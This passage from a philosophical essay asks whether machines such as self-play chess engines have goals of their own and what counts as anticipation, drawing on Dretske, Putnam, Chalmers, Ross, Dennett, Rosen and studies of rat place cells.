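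Fred Dretske thought that an inner state gets a meaning of its own, independent of any observer's purposes, through what the individual learns during its life. For example, a blue jay that gets sick after eating a monarch butterfly then avoids monarchs. Something in its brain already responded to the monarch's wing pattern, and learning connected this response to avoidance *because* it indicated the kind of butterfly that had made the bird ill. When Dennett raised the case of the survival robot, Dretske answered that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning but could not have it when it was first made.

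Dretske concluded from his account that there are no innate beliefs. The cuckoo is a difficult case for this view, because on hatching it rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned anything. Fodor raised a further problem. On Dretske's account, a state can misrepresent only once learning has fixed its meaning, but nothing marks the point at which an animal such as the jay stops learning.

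For a chess engine trained by self-play, there is practically a clear line between learning and later use. The engine plays against itself, and a training procedure adjusts its connections according to the results until the developers stop the training and release a fixed version. But a new difficulty replaces Fodor's. Thousands of people may download that version, and none of their copies has ever learned anything. Dretske's account leaves it unclear whether the copies have goals. Millikan's account handles this case better, since on her view functions normally pass from an original to its copies.

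The following table applies these accounts to two kinds of chess engine and to a brain.

| What gives a system its own goals | Hand-coded engine | Engine trained by self-play | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal powers like a brain's (Searle) | No sign of them | No sign of them | Has them |
| Non-physical reason (Hasker, Reppert) | Borrowed from the programmers | Borrowed from the programmers | Not sufficient by itself |
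| Nothing does, since all goals derive from a design history (Dennett) | Derived from its makers | Derived from its makers and its training | Derived from natural selection |
| A history of selection (Millikan) | Functions from its makers' intentions | The same, and perhaps others from training | Functions from natural selection and learning |
| Individual learning (Dretske) | No | Plausibly, at least for the original | Yes, for what it has learned |

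Self-play makes no difference to Searle's argument. He held that a symbol-manipulating machine can perform any calculation a neural network can, so networks are no nearer to understanding. Self-play matters most on Dretske's account, because the trained engine's connections result from what happened when it played, and nobody programmed in the rule that a bishop is worth three pawns. People did decide what would count as a win, but the jay didn't decide that sickness would put it off its food either. In both cases something outside the learner determined what counted as success, and the learner's own history determined how to pursue it.

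In 2022 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that Dretske's criteria for agency let in too much, because they cover any system that learns to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. An image classifier trained on labelled photographs does this. Butlin thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is different because it is sensitive to what an output leads to. A chess move affects the positions that follow, whereas the label a classifier gives to one photograph has no effect on the next photograph.

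Suppose two engines sacrifice a bishop in the same position. One learned by self-play, and its training favoured such sacrifices because they led to wins twenty moves later. The other learned to copy grandmasters' moves, and its training favoured the sacrifice because a grandmaster had played it, whether or not that player won. On Butlin's account, the first engine is an agent that pursues a win, while the second has only learned to give the expected answer. He later argued that reinforcement learners can act for reasons if they also use a model of their environment to search ahead. A hand-coded engine also searches ahead, but its programmers supplied the values that guide the search, so this argument doesn't cover it.

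All the historical accounts have the odd consequence that two identical machines could differ in whether they have goals of their own. A programmer could, by coincidence, type the same numbers into a second machine that the trained engine had acquired by learning. The two engines would then be identical inside and would play the same moves in every position. But only the first would have learned anything, so on Dretske's account only the first could have goals of its own. An opponent predicting its moves could ignore this difference.

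## Is the pattern in the system or in the observer? 1978–1996

Jerry Fodor doubted that a computer's calculations could be about chess just because of the program it runs. In *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978), he compared a program that simulates a game of chess with one that simulates a war. Programmers use words such as "knight" or "division", which a compiler translates into instructions about numbered memory locations. Fodor pointed out that the two programs might be identical after this translation. An instruction to subtract 3 from the number in location 417 could record the loss of a knight in the chess program and the loss of three divisions in the war program, and the computer would go through the same electrical states in both cases.

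According to Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, Fodor's targets were artificial intelligence in general and procedural semantics in particular. In procedural semantics, a word's meaning is the procedure a computer carries out on receiving it. Fodor's example is awkward for this theory because the same procedure is about chess in one case and war in the other. One remedy is to give the computer a camera and an arm, so that the number in location 417 changes when a real knight leaves a real board. But this remedy relies on the computer's surroundings, so the program alone still doesn't determine what its states are about.

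Fodor's example allows that the computer is running one definite program, but Hilary Putnam, John Searle and James Ross later argued that the physical facts don't determine even that. If they were right, the statement that a chess engine is searching for a mate would describe only how somebody chooses to interpret the engine.

### A rock that matches a lamp

By 1988 Putnam had turned against functionalism, which he had helped to found. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality*, he offered a proof that every ordinary open system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings affect, and a finite automaton is any machine with a finite machine table, like the car-park barrier.

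Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof using a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Suppose the machine is a lamp that is on for a minute (A) and then off for a minute (B), and we want a rock to match it from 12:00 to 12:07.

1. The rock's total physical state, down to the last particle, never repeats. Putnam's reason was that radiation and gravity from natural clocks, such as moving planets, constantly affect it.
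2. Call the whole range of states that the rock passes through in the first minute *s*<sub>1</sub>, the range for the second minute *s*<sub>2</sub>, and so on up to *s*<sub>7</sub>.
3. Define *a* as "*s*<sub>1</sub> or *s*<sub>3</sub> or *s*<sub>5</sub> or *s*<sub>7</sub>", and *b* as "*s*<sub>2</sub> or *s*<sub>4</sub> or *s*<sub>6</sub>".
4. Let *a* stand for the lamp's being on and *b* for its being off.

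| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | *s*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>2</sub> | *s*<sub>3</sub> | *s*<sub>4</sub> | *s*<sub>5</sub> | *s*<sub>6</sub> | *s*<sub>7</sub> |
| Counts as | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| State of the lamp | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The same method works for any sequence of states, however long, so if running the right program were enough to have a mind, a rock would have one.

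Putnam admitted that a rock can't match a machine with inputs and outputs, because it doesn't give the right outputs. But he claimed that anything with the right inputs and outputs also has the right inner states. Functionalism would then amount to behaviourism, and a functionalist could no longer distinguish Block's conversation machine from a person by what happens inside it.

Searle drew a similar conclusion in 1990, with a less detailed argument. He claimed that under some interpretation the wall of his room was running the word processor WordStar. In his view, something is a computer because people interpret it as one, not because of its physics.

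### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched only one run of the machine. To implement a program, a system must have states that would lead to the right successors however the system came to be in them. The rock's states don't do this, because a cloud passing over at 12:03 might have sent the rock into a state that isn't on the list.

Chalmers then showed that this reply isn't enough for a machine without inputs. If the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably runs through a series of states whatever happens around it, we can define *a* and *b* by the states of that part. Some machines also have states that don't come up on a given run. To cover those, the rock needs a "dial", a part that stays wherever someone sets it, such as a mark on its surface. Chalmers accepted that anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs. He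 concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. A videotape of his life would go through the same sequence of states, but that sequence could not have changed in response to anything.

The rock example has a more serious problem if we add a button to the lamp. Pressing the button during any minute keeps the lamp as it is for the next minute.

| State now | Next state if nobody presses | Next state if somebody presses |
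|---|---|---|
| A (on) | B | A |
| B (off) | A | B |

If a tap on the rock counts as a press, the rock still matches the lamp on the actual run, because nobody taps it between 12:00 and 12:07. But suppose somebody had tapped it half a minute after 12:02, when it was in *s*<sub>3</sub>, which counts as A. The lamp would have stayed on after a press, so the rock should have gone into another state that counts as A. If the clock inside the rock had carried on regardless, the rock would have gone into *s*<sub>4</sub>, which counts as B. We can't fix this by counting *s*<sub>4</sub> as A, because *s*<sub>4</sub> also follows when nobody taps, and then it has to count as B. If the tap had instead put the rock into a new state, Putnam's list wouldn't include that state.

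If every possible series of taps left the rock in a different condition, one could extend the list to cover the new states. An ordinary rock doesn't keep such a record, but a machine could. Chalmers found that this brings back part of Putnam's result. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If we give the first machine a dial and a complete record of its inputs, it also satisfies the definition of implementing the prime-tester.

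Chalmers therefore tightened the definition. The states of most programs have parts, such as the contents of separate memory locations. He required each part to correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the right result to follow from every combination of parts, including combinations that never occur. A system could still meet these requirements in an unintended way if each region recorded the previous state of every other region. With three regions, the system would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size. Chalmers thought that such a system shouldn't count as running the program, but he left open how to exclude it.

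A chess computer meets the stricter requirement easily. In the earlier example, changing the stored score of one reply changed the program's move. A rock has no corresponding place where a small change would have led to the other move. Searle's wall fails the requirement for a similar reason. If someone types a K in WordStar, a K appears in the document, but no part of the wall is related to the rest in that way.

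Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, fell back on a weaker claim, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same series of states as a given program on one particular run. The title refers to a real puzzle about consciousness, and Chalmers mentions the philosopher Tim Maudlin's version of it. Blocking a connection in a part of the brain that is idle at the moment changes what the brain would have done, but it seems odd that it should change what the person is experiencing. Anticipation doesn't raise the same puzzle, because what would have happened is part of what we mean by "anticipation". An action depends on a prediction only if a different prediction could have led to a different action.

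### One circuit, two functions

Chalmers's reply does not answer Fodor. An electronic circuit can be built so that its output voltage is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. If a high voltage stands for "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the circuit computes "and". If a low voltage stands for "true", the output is true when at least one input is true, so it computes "or". Both readings are correct for every possible input, including those the circuit never receives.

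If a chess program and a war program compile to identical code, every "what if" about the chess game matches a "what if" about the war, so testing the computer with different inputs will never favour one reading over the other. Chalmers accepted that most systems implement several automata at once, and denied only that every system implements every complex one. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argued that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow a single system to run several complex automata at once. If running the right automaton is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds.

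Chalmers accepted some cases of this kind. He expected a computer running two sufficiently advanced programs to have two minds. He gave the same answer to Searle's Chinese room, where the man's brain forms one causal system and the marks on the paper form another.

Fodor's point weakens the claim that the engine anticipates *checkmate* more than the claim that it anticipates anything at all. Before sending out the code for a move, the engine works through the codes that might come back, and its choice depends on them. That is true whether the codes stand for chess moves or troop movements. So one could say that the engine predicts its own future inputs, whatever they mean to people. To say that those inputs are about chess, we have to look at what the engine is connected to or how it came about.

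### Ross's argument that thought isn't physical

Putnam used the ambiguity of physical systems against functionalism. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, used it against the view that thinking is wholly physical. His main argument has two premises:

1. Some thinking has a single definite form. Someone who adds two numbers is doing something that would give the right sum for any other pair, as long as she made no mistakes.
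2. No physical process has a single definite form, because it always fits several incompatible functions equally well.

He concluded that some thinking is not wholly a physical process or a function connecting physical states. He allowed that thought might still need a physical medium, as speech does.

For the second premise, Ross borrowed an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. *Quus* is an operation that gives the same result as *plus* when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If a calculator has only dealt with smaller numbers, its answers don't show that it is computing *plus* rather than *quus*. Somebody could test it by typing in 68 and 57, for which *plus* gives 125 and *quus* gives 5, so Ross moved the difference to a point the machine will never reach, if necessary one it could not reach within the life of the universe. He concluded that a machine only simulates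 addition and "adds the way puppets walk".

The appeal to what would have happened partly answers this, because an engineer can see from the circuit that 68 + 57 would give 125 even if nobody types it in. But addition applies to infinitely many numbers, and every physical machine has a limit. A calculator with eight digits, for example, cannot handle twenty-digit numbers. Ross is therefore right that everything the calculator does or could do fits both addition and an operation that differs from addition only for numbers too large for the calculator.

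His argument is weaker for chess, because chess has a finite number of positions. A program that can list the legal moves in any position covers every case, so there are no cases beyond its reach where rival rules could differ.

The first premise is harder to assess, because people have limits too. Someone adding up a restaurant bill couldn't finish a sum with a billion digits, and would make mistakes on a long column. Kripke had raised his puzzle about people, and he drew the sceptical conclusion that no fact settles whether someone means plus or quus. Ross disagreed. An argument of the form "if *p* then *q*; *p*; therefore *q*" is valid because nothing of that form can lead from truth to falsehood. If our reasoning were indefinite between this form and an invalid one, he argued, none of it would be valid and we could do no logic or mathematics. He added that anyone who says we only approximate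 addition must already have exact addition in mind to say what we are approximating.

This makes it hard to deny that we can think about addition. But Ross doesn't explain how being immaterial would help. If a single physical act of adding up a bill could equally be a case of quadding, we need to know why a single immaterial act couldn't be. He answers that the form of addition is wholly present in the thought. That has to be true for his argument to work, but he doesn't explain how it comes about. A physicalist has a similar problem. She must either find physical facts that make a thought be about plus instead of quus, or accept, as Dennett does, that thoughts are less definite than they seem.

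The argument still has defenders. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, developed parts that Ross had only sketched and replied to several critics. Johns (2013), in *Why physicalism seems to be (and is) incompatible with intentionality*, tried to derive a contradiction from the idea of a machine that can think about its own physical states.

### Bars in the noise

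Chalmers argued that a computer objectively runs some programs and not others. Even so, it may have goals only in the sense that people find it convenient to describe it as having them. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to say when a pattern really exists, starting with pictures that have nothing to do with minds.

Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed every row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars. It then changed some of the dots at random, more in some pictures than in others. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, sending "five black bars" and a list of the exceptions takes fewer.

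Her saving depends on the proportion *p* of dots that are wrong. The best possible code for the exceptions takes on average about 900 × [−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)] bits, and she needs a few more bits to describe the bars.

| Dots that are wrong | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

If half the dots are wrong, a description that mentions the bars is no shorter than a full listing of the dots. Dennett held that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern can therefore exist before anyone notices it. Creatures with different eyes might see patterns that we miss, and we would miss the bars if someone printed the same data as a string of digits.

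Giving the pictures short names doesn't count as compressing them. Sending "picture D" takes only a few bits, but a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long. Describing Putnam's rock as alternating between *a* and *b* doesn't compress anything either, because the description needs a list of which of the rock's states count as *a* and which as *b*, and the list gets longer every minute. By Dennett's test, then, the alternation isn't a real pattern in the rock.

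### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. McCarthy had already suggested it as a simplified model of the world in *The "Life" cellular automaton* (1975). It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and at each tick of the clock a single rule determines what happens to it:

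- If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick.
- Otherwise the cell is off at the next tick.

Suppose three cells in a horizontal line are on and everything around them is off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The cells at the ends have only one each, so they turn off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each, so they turn on. The line is now vertical, and at the next tick it is horizontal again.

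Other arrangements travel, such as the *glider*, a shape made of five "on" cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal after four ticks. Cells can't move, but someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict where the next cells will come on without applying the rule to every square. She can also learn that an arrangement called an *eater* will destroy a glider in four ticks and then usually repair itself, although stray cells can interfere. Dennett compared predicting this way to taking the design stance, and applying the rule cell by cell to taking the physical stance.

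With enough gliders and eaters, one can in principle build a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation a computer can. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine with such a computer inside it would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. The Turing machine can therefore run a chess program and play against itself.

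An observer who doesn't know this sees only flickering dots on the screen. Another observer works out which streams of gliders stand for which chess moves. She sees that a rook can take an undefended queen and predicts that the stream for "rook takes queen" will come next. According to Dennett, making the same prediction from the rule would require following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. That is around 10<sup>18</sup> steps, which would take about thirty years on a computer that does a billion per second.

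The chess player's predictions may be wrong, because the program may be weak or debris may drift in and break the machine, while predictions made from the rule never fail. But the grid contains only cells that follow the rule, with no non-physical ingredient. If the chess player's predictions keep succeeding, then describing the program as aiming for checkmate captures some kind of order among the cells themselves.

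### Between realism and fiction

Dennett called his position mild realism and placed it between Fodor's view and two ways of denying that beliefs are real. Fodor thought beliefs are sentences written in the brain in a "language of thought", and that folk psychology, our everyday talk of beliefs and desires, works because it picks out these sentences despite some noise. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better way of predicting people, after which we would stop talking about beliefs. Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only for the observers who see it.

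Dennett answered Rorty by contrasting folk psychology with astrology. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, he argued, but nobody has got rich by betting on them, "only by selling the patterns to others". People constantly bet on one another's beliefs and desires and succeed, as when a driver pulls out because she thinks the other driver has seen her. Against Churchland, he argued that a more accurate theory might take so much work to apply that people would keep using folk psychology.

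Dennett replied to Fodor that orderly behaviour doesn't need a matching orderly process behind it. He made another set of bars without any instruction to print ten black dots and then ten white. One program scattered black dots more thickly around five positions along each row, which gave blurred bands. A second program then repeatedly picked a strip three dots high at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Edges gradually appeared, though neither program specified where an edge should be. Similarly, the chess program had a habit of bringing its queen out early that no line of its code stated.

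Beliefs, for Dennett, are therefore something like centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity isn't one of its particles and can't be cut out of it, but an engineer who gets it wrong will build a crane that falls over. Dennett compared it with an equally precise point, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. Both points exist in the same sense, but only the centre of gravity helps explain what happens.

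### Rival patterns

Two observers may find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones sees the dots as bars with a lot of noise. Brown has a more complicated rule that also predicts much of what Jones dismisses as noise. Both can make money by betting on the next dot, provided they allow for their errors. Brown claims his pattern is more real, and Jones answers that his own is easier to use, so he can place more bets.

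The compression test can settle some of these disputes. Suppose that in a picture of 900 dots, Jones is wrong about 25% of the dots and Brown about 5%. Jones needs about 730 bits to list his exceptions, and Brown needs about 258. Brown's description is shorter overall unless his rule takes at least 472 more bits to state than Jones's. The test does not measure ease of use, and Jones may well prefer a longer description that he can apply in his head.

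Dennett believed that some disputes have no such solution. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. The theories mostly agree and have equally good records, but Brown's implies that she will kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. If she kills herself, Jones can count it as one of the errors he expected, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted that she would order steak instead of lobster. Dennett concluded that both patterns could be real, and that no deeper fact would decide which of them captured what she really believed.

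Two patterns could conceivably do equally well over a lifetime, but it is harder to accept that nothing else about Ella could decide between them. Dennett granted that a closer look at her in the last moments would favour Brown, and that a detailed enough look much earlier might too. He set this evidence aside because using it would mean leaving the intentional stance. Someone who thinks beliefs are states that cause behaviour has no reason to set it aside. Such evidence is easy to get for a chess engine. If one observer thinks an engine gave up a bishop to attack the king and another thinks it overlooked the capture, they can check the search record for the capture.

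### Useful to whom?

The Game of Life example also has a weakness that the pictures don't. The rule and the starting position already describe everything that will happen on the grid, so adding that the machine wants to win doesn't make a complete description any shorter. The chess player saves time by assuming that it wants to win, but only because she ignores nearly all the detail. This seems to reflect her limits, since Dennett's Martians, who can calculate anything, wouldn't need to save time.

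But the saving is possible only because of how the machine works. A chess position fits into about 256 bits, at four bits a square, plus a few more for details such as whose turn it is. Someone who has those bits and understands chess can make a good guess at the next move of a machine with ten trillion cells. For most collections of ten trillion cells, no summary of that size would help. This one works for the chess machine whether or not anybody needs it. Our interests explain why we look for summaries about chess, but not why the summaries succeed.

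Successful prediction can still be too weak a test of whether a system has goals. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) discusses tiny nickel spheres that physicists floated on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed snakes that pumped water out at both ends. When a plastic bead blocked the flow at one end, the snake began to swim with the bead as its head, picking up loose spheres and speeding up as it grew. One of the physicists joked that it had a very bad temper. The physicists understood the forces involved and still found it natural to describe the snake as a hunter.

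Describing the snake as hungry correctly predicts that it will collect more spheres, but so does saying that loose spheres stick to it. The description of hunger would be more useful if it also predicted what the snake would do when something came between it and the spheres. Beim Graben suggested that true believers are systems whose intentional description remains stable when the conditions of observation change. A chess engine does fairly well by that standard. A player who assumes that it is trying to win will still predict its moves better than one who doesn't when it faces a new opponent or an unfamiliar position, or when its moves appear on a different screen.

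## When a prediction counts as anticipation, 1985–2026

An opponent can predict a chess engine's moves without learning whether the engine predicts hers. To find out, she needs a definition of anticipation that she can check against what happens inside the machine. The best-known is Robert Rosen's, from 1985.

### Rosen's definition

According to Rosen, an anticipatory system contains a predictive model of itself or its surroundings, and changes its state now based on what the model predicts for a later time. The model need not be accurate. He wanted to know how having a predictive model affects a system's behaviour, and he thought such models operate even at the molecular level.

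One of his examples was forward activation in a cell. Suppose a cell turns substance A into B, B into C and C into D, with a different enzyme for each step. A surge of A leads to a surge of C shortly afterwards. If A also speeds up the enzyme that removes C, that enzyme is already working faster when the extra C arrives. The concentration of A serves as a very simple model because it indicates a later level of C.

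Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, discusses an equation that, in slightly different symbols, is

*S*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*S*(*t*), *P*(*t* + 1)).

Here *S*(*t*) is the system's present state, *P*(*t* + 1) is its predicted next state, and *F* is the rule that combines them. A heating controller might measure 20 °C in two rooms. Its model predicts that one will stay at 20 °C for the next hour and that the other will fall to 16 °C, because the sun is about to leave its windows. So the controller heats only the second room.

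However, the controller has to calculate its prediction from something it already has, such as the time of day and a plan of the building. If we write this calculation as *P*(*t* + 1) = *M*(*S*(*t*)) and substitute it into the equation, the next state depends on the present state alone. Anyone who looks only at how states follow one another therefore can't tell an anticipatory system from a complicated reactive one. The two differ in what causes their behaviour. Chrisley requires the prediction to be a real part of the system that affects what it does, so a stone can't become anticipatory just because somebody decides to see it that way.

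Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, divide Rosen's account into four conditions. In a form that an investigator could check, they are roughly these:

- The system contains a model of something. If we encode the thing's present state and let the model run, we should get the same result as if we had let the thing itself run and then encoded its later state.
- The model gets ahead, reaching the result for a later time before that time comes.
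- The system acts on the result. If somebody changed the prediction and nothing else, the action could change too.
- Acting on the model helps to preserve something about the system, such as the organisation that keeps an organism alive.

The last condition comes from Rosen's wider account of organisms. Neither his short definition nor the working definition of anticipation includes it.

### From a forecast to a floodgate

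A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. Satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations supply measurements, but these leave gaps, so forecasters fill in the starting state by combining the measurements with the model's latest short-range forecast. The computer then uses equations for air movement, heat and moisture to calculate how fast conditions in each box are changing.

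Suppose the boxes are 10 km wide, one box is at 15 °C, and its western neighbour is at 12 °C. A west wind of 10 metres a second carries the cooler air across. The temperature changes by 3 °C over 10,000 metres, so the box cools by 10 × 3/10,000 = 0.003 °C a second. Over a five-minute step it cools by 0.9 °C, to 14.1 °C. The computer does the same for every box and every quantity, then starts again from the new values. It needs 288 of these steps to reach the same time tomorrow.

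Small errors in the starting state grow, so forecasting centres run the model many times from slightly different states. If 35 runs out of 50 bring rain on Saturday, forecasters can put the chance of rain at about 70%, before they correct for the model's known faults. Some newer models use patterns learned from decades of past records instead of solving the equations step by step. Both kinds of model can calculate a week of weather in far less than a week, so the forecast is ready before the weather it describes.

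In a description published by the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS, 2019), the philosopher Roberto Poli says that anticipation requires both a forward-looking attitude and acting on its result. By this standard, seeing a weather forecast and taking an umbrella to work is anticipatory, but the forecast alone is not.

Rosen's wording is less clear on this point, because he requires only a change of state. A weather model's last forecast helps determine the starting state of its next run, so in a sense the model changes state in accord with a prediction. But it does not act in response to the weather it has predicted. Poli's requirement of action and the working definition both exclude this case.

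Some forecasts lead to action in the world. When a hurricane threatens the United States, a government jet drops instruments into the air around it. Planners can choose where to fly by finding where uncertainty in the model's runs matters most. One forecast can therefore help determine the measurements that go into the next, although people still plan the flights and fly the aircraft.

The computer that controls the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam receives water-level forecasts and can close two enormous gates across the waterway before the sea gets too high. It usually does so when the predicted level at Rotterdam reaches about 3 metres above the Dutch reference level. In December 2023 the barrier closed automatically because of high water for the first time.

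If the barrier works, the flood doesn't happen. The computer has predicted how high the water would rise with the gates open, much as a chess program predicts a mate and then avoids it. It also has to allow for the effect of closing the gates, because river water builds up behind them. Chrisley makes the general point that a system whose actions affect its later inputs must predict those actions to predict the inputs properly.

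Together, the forecasting system, the computer and the gates meet the working definition of anticipation. It would be odd to say that the weather model alone anticipates the flood, since it would produce the same forecast if nobody had built a barrier. The gates alone don't anticipate it either, because without the forecast they have nothing to act on. We already talk about people this way. We say that a goalkeeper anticipates a shot, even though different parts of her body see the ball and jump for it.

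The woman with the umbrella is a harder case for Rosen because her model of the atmosphere is in a computer somewhere else. Poli (2017), in *Introducing anticipation*, allows for this by saying that someone who acts on a weather forecast is using an external model. One could also enlarge the system to include the forecasting centre, but it would then include almost everybody in the country. A simpler answer is that the woman has a small model of her own. She gets the prediction of rain from the forecast, but she has to work out for herself that she will get wet if she goes out unprotected, and she acts on that prediction.

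### Catching a ball without working out where it will land

Daniel Dubois, who studies anticipatory systems, distinguished two kinds of anticipation. *Weak* anticipation uses a model, as Rosen's definition requires. In *strong* anticipation, a system anticipates without a model, through its lawful interaction with its surroundings. Stepp and Turvey (2009) argue in *On strong anticipation* that strong anticipation may explain much behaviour that scientists usually attribute to internal models.

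They use a baseball fielder running to catch a high ball as an example. She could estimate the ball's speed and direction and calculate where it will land, but there is an easier method. If we ignore air resistance and take gravity as 10 metres per second per second, a ball that leaves the bat at ground level, moving forwards at 20 metres per second and upwards at the same speed, will land four seconds later, 80 metres away. The table shows the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder, which indicates how high the ball appears on an upright screen in front of her.

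| Fielder's distance from the bat | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds | How the ball appears to rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0.38 | 1.00 | Directly overhead | Faster and faster |
| 80 m | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | At a steady rate |
| 100 m | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.38 | More and more slowly |

A fielder can reach the place where a ball comes down without predicting the place or the time, by running so that the ball appears to rise at a steady speed. She runs back if it seems to be speeding up and forwards if it seems to be slowing down. Researchers disagree about which visual cues fielders actually use, and Stepp and Turvey also describe a rival strategy for balls hit to one side.

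The same possibility applies to the cat in Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's 1943 example. The mouse starts 6 metres north of the cat and runs east at 3 metres a second. The cat catches it by moving east at 3 metres a second and north at 4, which keeps the mouse due north of it throughout. A cat that simply kept the mouse in the same compass direction would take exactly this path, so catching the mouse doesn't prove that the cat predicted anything.

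An experimenter could test this by letting the mouse run behind a sofa. A cat with a model of the mouse's path could go to the far end and wait, but a cat that was only keeping the mouse in a fixed direction could no longer see what it was steering by. The fielder's method also takes time. A penalty kick travelling at 28 metres a second covers 11 metres in about 0.4 seconds, so a goalkeeper has very little chance to adjust while moving.

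If the fielder really uses only the ball's apparent motion, she is reacting very well to something she can see, not anticipating the ball's landing in the sense used here. Stepp and Turvey would count this as anticipation because she and the ball form a single system whose behaviour brings them together. That description explains why the method works, but it doesn't identify a prediction that her running depends on.

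Liu (2012), in *Intentionality of Strong Anticipation in Motor Behaviors*, argues that strong anticipation is the more basic kind and that internal models mainly add speed and efficiency. He imagines a shooter who hits the target once in ten shots. A coach simulates ten shots, picks the best and has the shooter fire that one, so that every shot hits. Liu holds that the shooter's activity is directed at the target even without the coach. That seems right, but it makes the activity goal-directed rather than anticipatory, because only the coach considers what each shot would do.

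### A laser that runs ahead of another

Stepp and Turvey's other main example is a pair of lasers connected so that light from the first affects the second but nothing travels back. The first laser's brightness varies chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in its state soon lead to very different behaviour. Yet the second laser can go through the same variations *before* the first does. This is called *anticipating synchronisation*.

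The explanation is a delay. A simplified pair of equations describes the first laser's state, *x*, and the second's, *y*, where ′ means the rate of change:

*x*′(*t*) = −*a* *x*(*t*) − *b* sin *x*(*t* − *τ*)

*y*′(*t*) = −*a* *y*(*t*) − *b* sin *x*(*t*)

The first laser responds to its own light after a delay of *τ*, but the second receives that light almost at once. Suppose Anna writes herself instructions every day and follows them a week later, while Beth gets a copy and follows it immediately. Beth will do everything a week before Anna without needing to predict what Anna will do.

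The mathematics shows why the second laser settles into this lead.

1. At the later time *t* + *τ*, the first equation becomes *x*′(*t* + *τ*) = −*a* *x*(*t* + *τ*) − *b* sin *x*(*t*).
2. Let *d* be the gap between the second laser now and the first laser after the delay, so that *d* = *y*(*t*) − *x*(*t* + *τ*).
3. Subtracting the equation in step 1 from the equation for *y* removes the sine terms and leaves *d*′ = −*a* *d*.
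4. If *a* is positive, the gap shrinks towards zero. With *a* equal to 1 per second, a gap of 8 falls to about 3 after one second and 0.4 after three.

In another arrangement, the delay is in the second system, which compares its own past state with the first system's present state and adjusts itself to remove the difference. Once those two states match, the second system's present state matches the state the first will reach one delay later. This works only for suitable delays and connection strengths.

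Stepp and Turvey define anticipating as keeping ahead of something else in this way. The definition is too broad for the purpose here, since a kitchen clock set ten minutes fast keeps ahead of an accurate one. Getting one chaotic laser to keep ahead of another is much harder, because setting it early and leaving it alone would not keep the two in step. But the second laser doesn't do anything about what the first is going to do.

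The claim that the second laser contains no model is also doubtful. It passes through the same states as the first in the same order, but sooner, so by the test of correspondence it is a model of the first laser, much as Kelvin's tide predictor was a model of a harbour. If an engineer connected its output to a shutter that closed before the first laser became dangerously bright, the whole device would anticipate. Stepp and Turvey resist the word "model" because they have in mind a separate simulation that the system uses. The lasers show that a prediction can exist without such a simulation, but a prediction counts as anticipation only if it affects what happens next.

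### What a rat's brain does before the rat moves

The idea that brains predict by running an inner model goes back as far as Aristotle, according to Pezzulo, Butz and colleagues in *The Challenge of Anticipation*. They suggest the idea keeps returning because thinking ahead feels like running such a model. Many scientists have resisted it because introspection and metaphor are poor evidence.

Recordings from rats provide better evidence. A *place cell* in the hippocampus fires mostly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Once experimenters know each cell's place, they can estimate the rat's position from the cells' activity. When the rat pauses, though, the cells sometimes fire in a sequence that corresponds to a path leading away from it. The sequence lasts a fraction of a second, much less time than the rat would take to run the path.

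Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place-cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded up to about 250 hippocampal cells at once in each of four rats. The rats looked for food in a square arena two metres across with 36 small wells in the floor. The food alternated between an unpredictable well and a "home" well that stayed the same for the session. Before a rat set off for home, the cells tended to fire in sequences that traced a path from its current position to the home well, and these sequences predicted the path it was about to take. They did so even when the rat had not made that particular journey before, so the brain was not simply replaying an old run.

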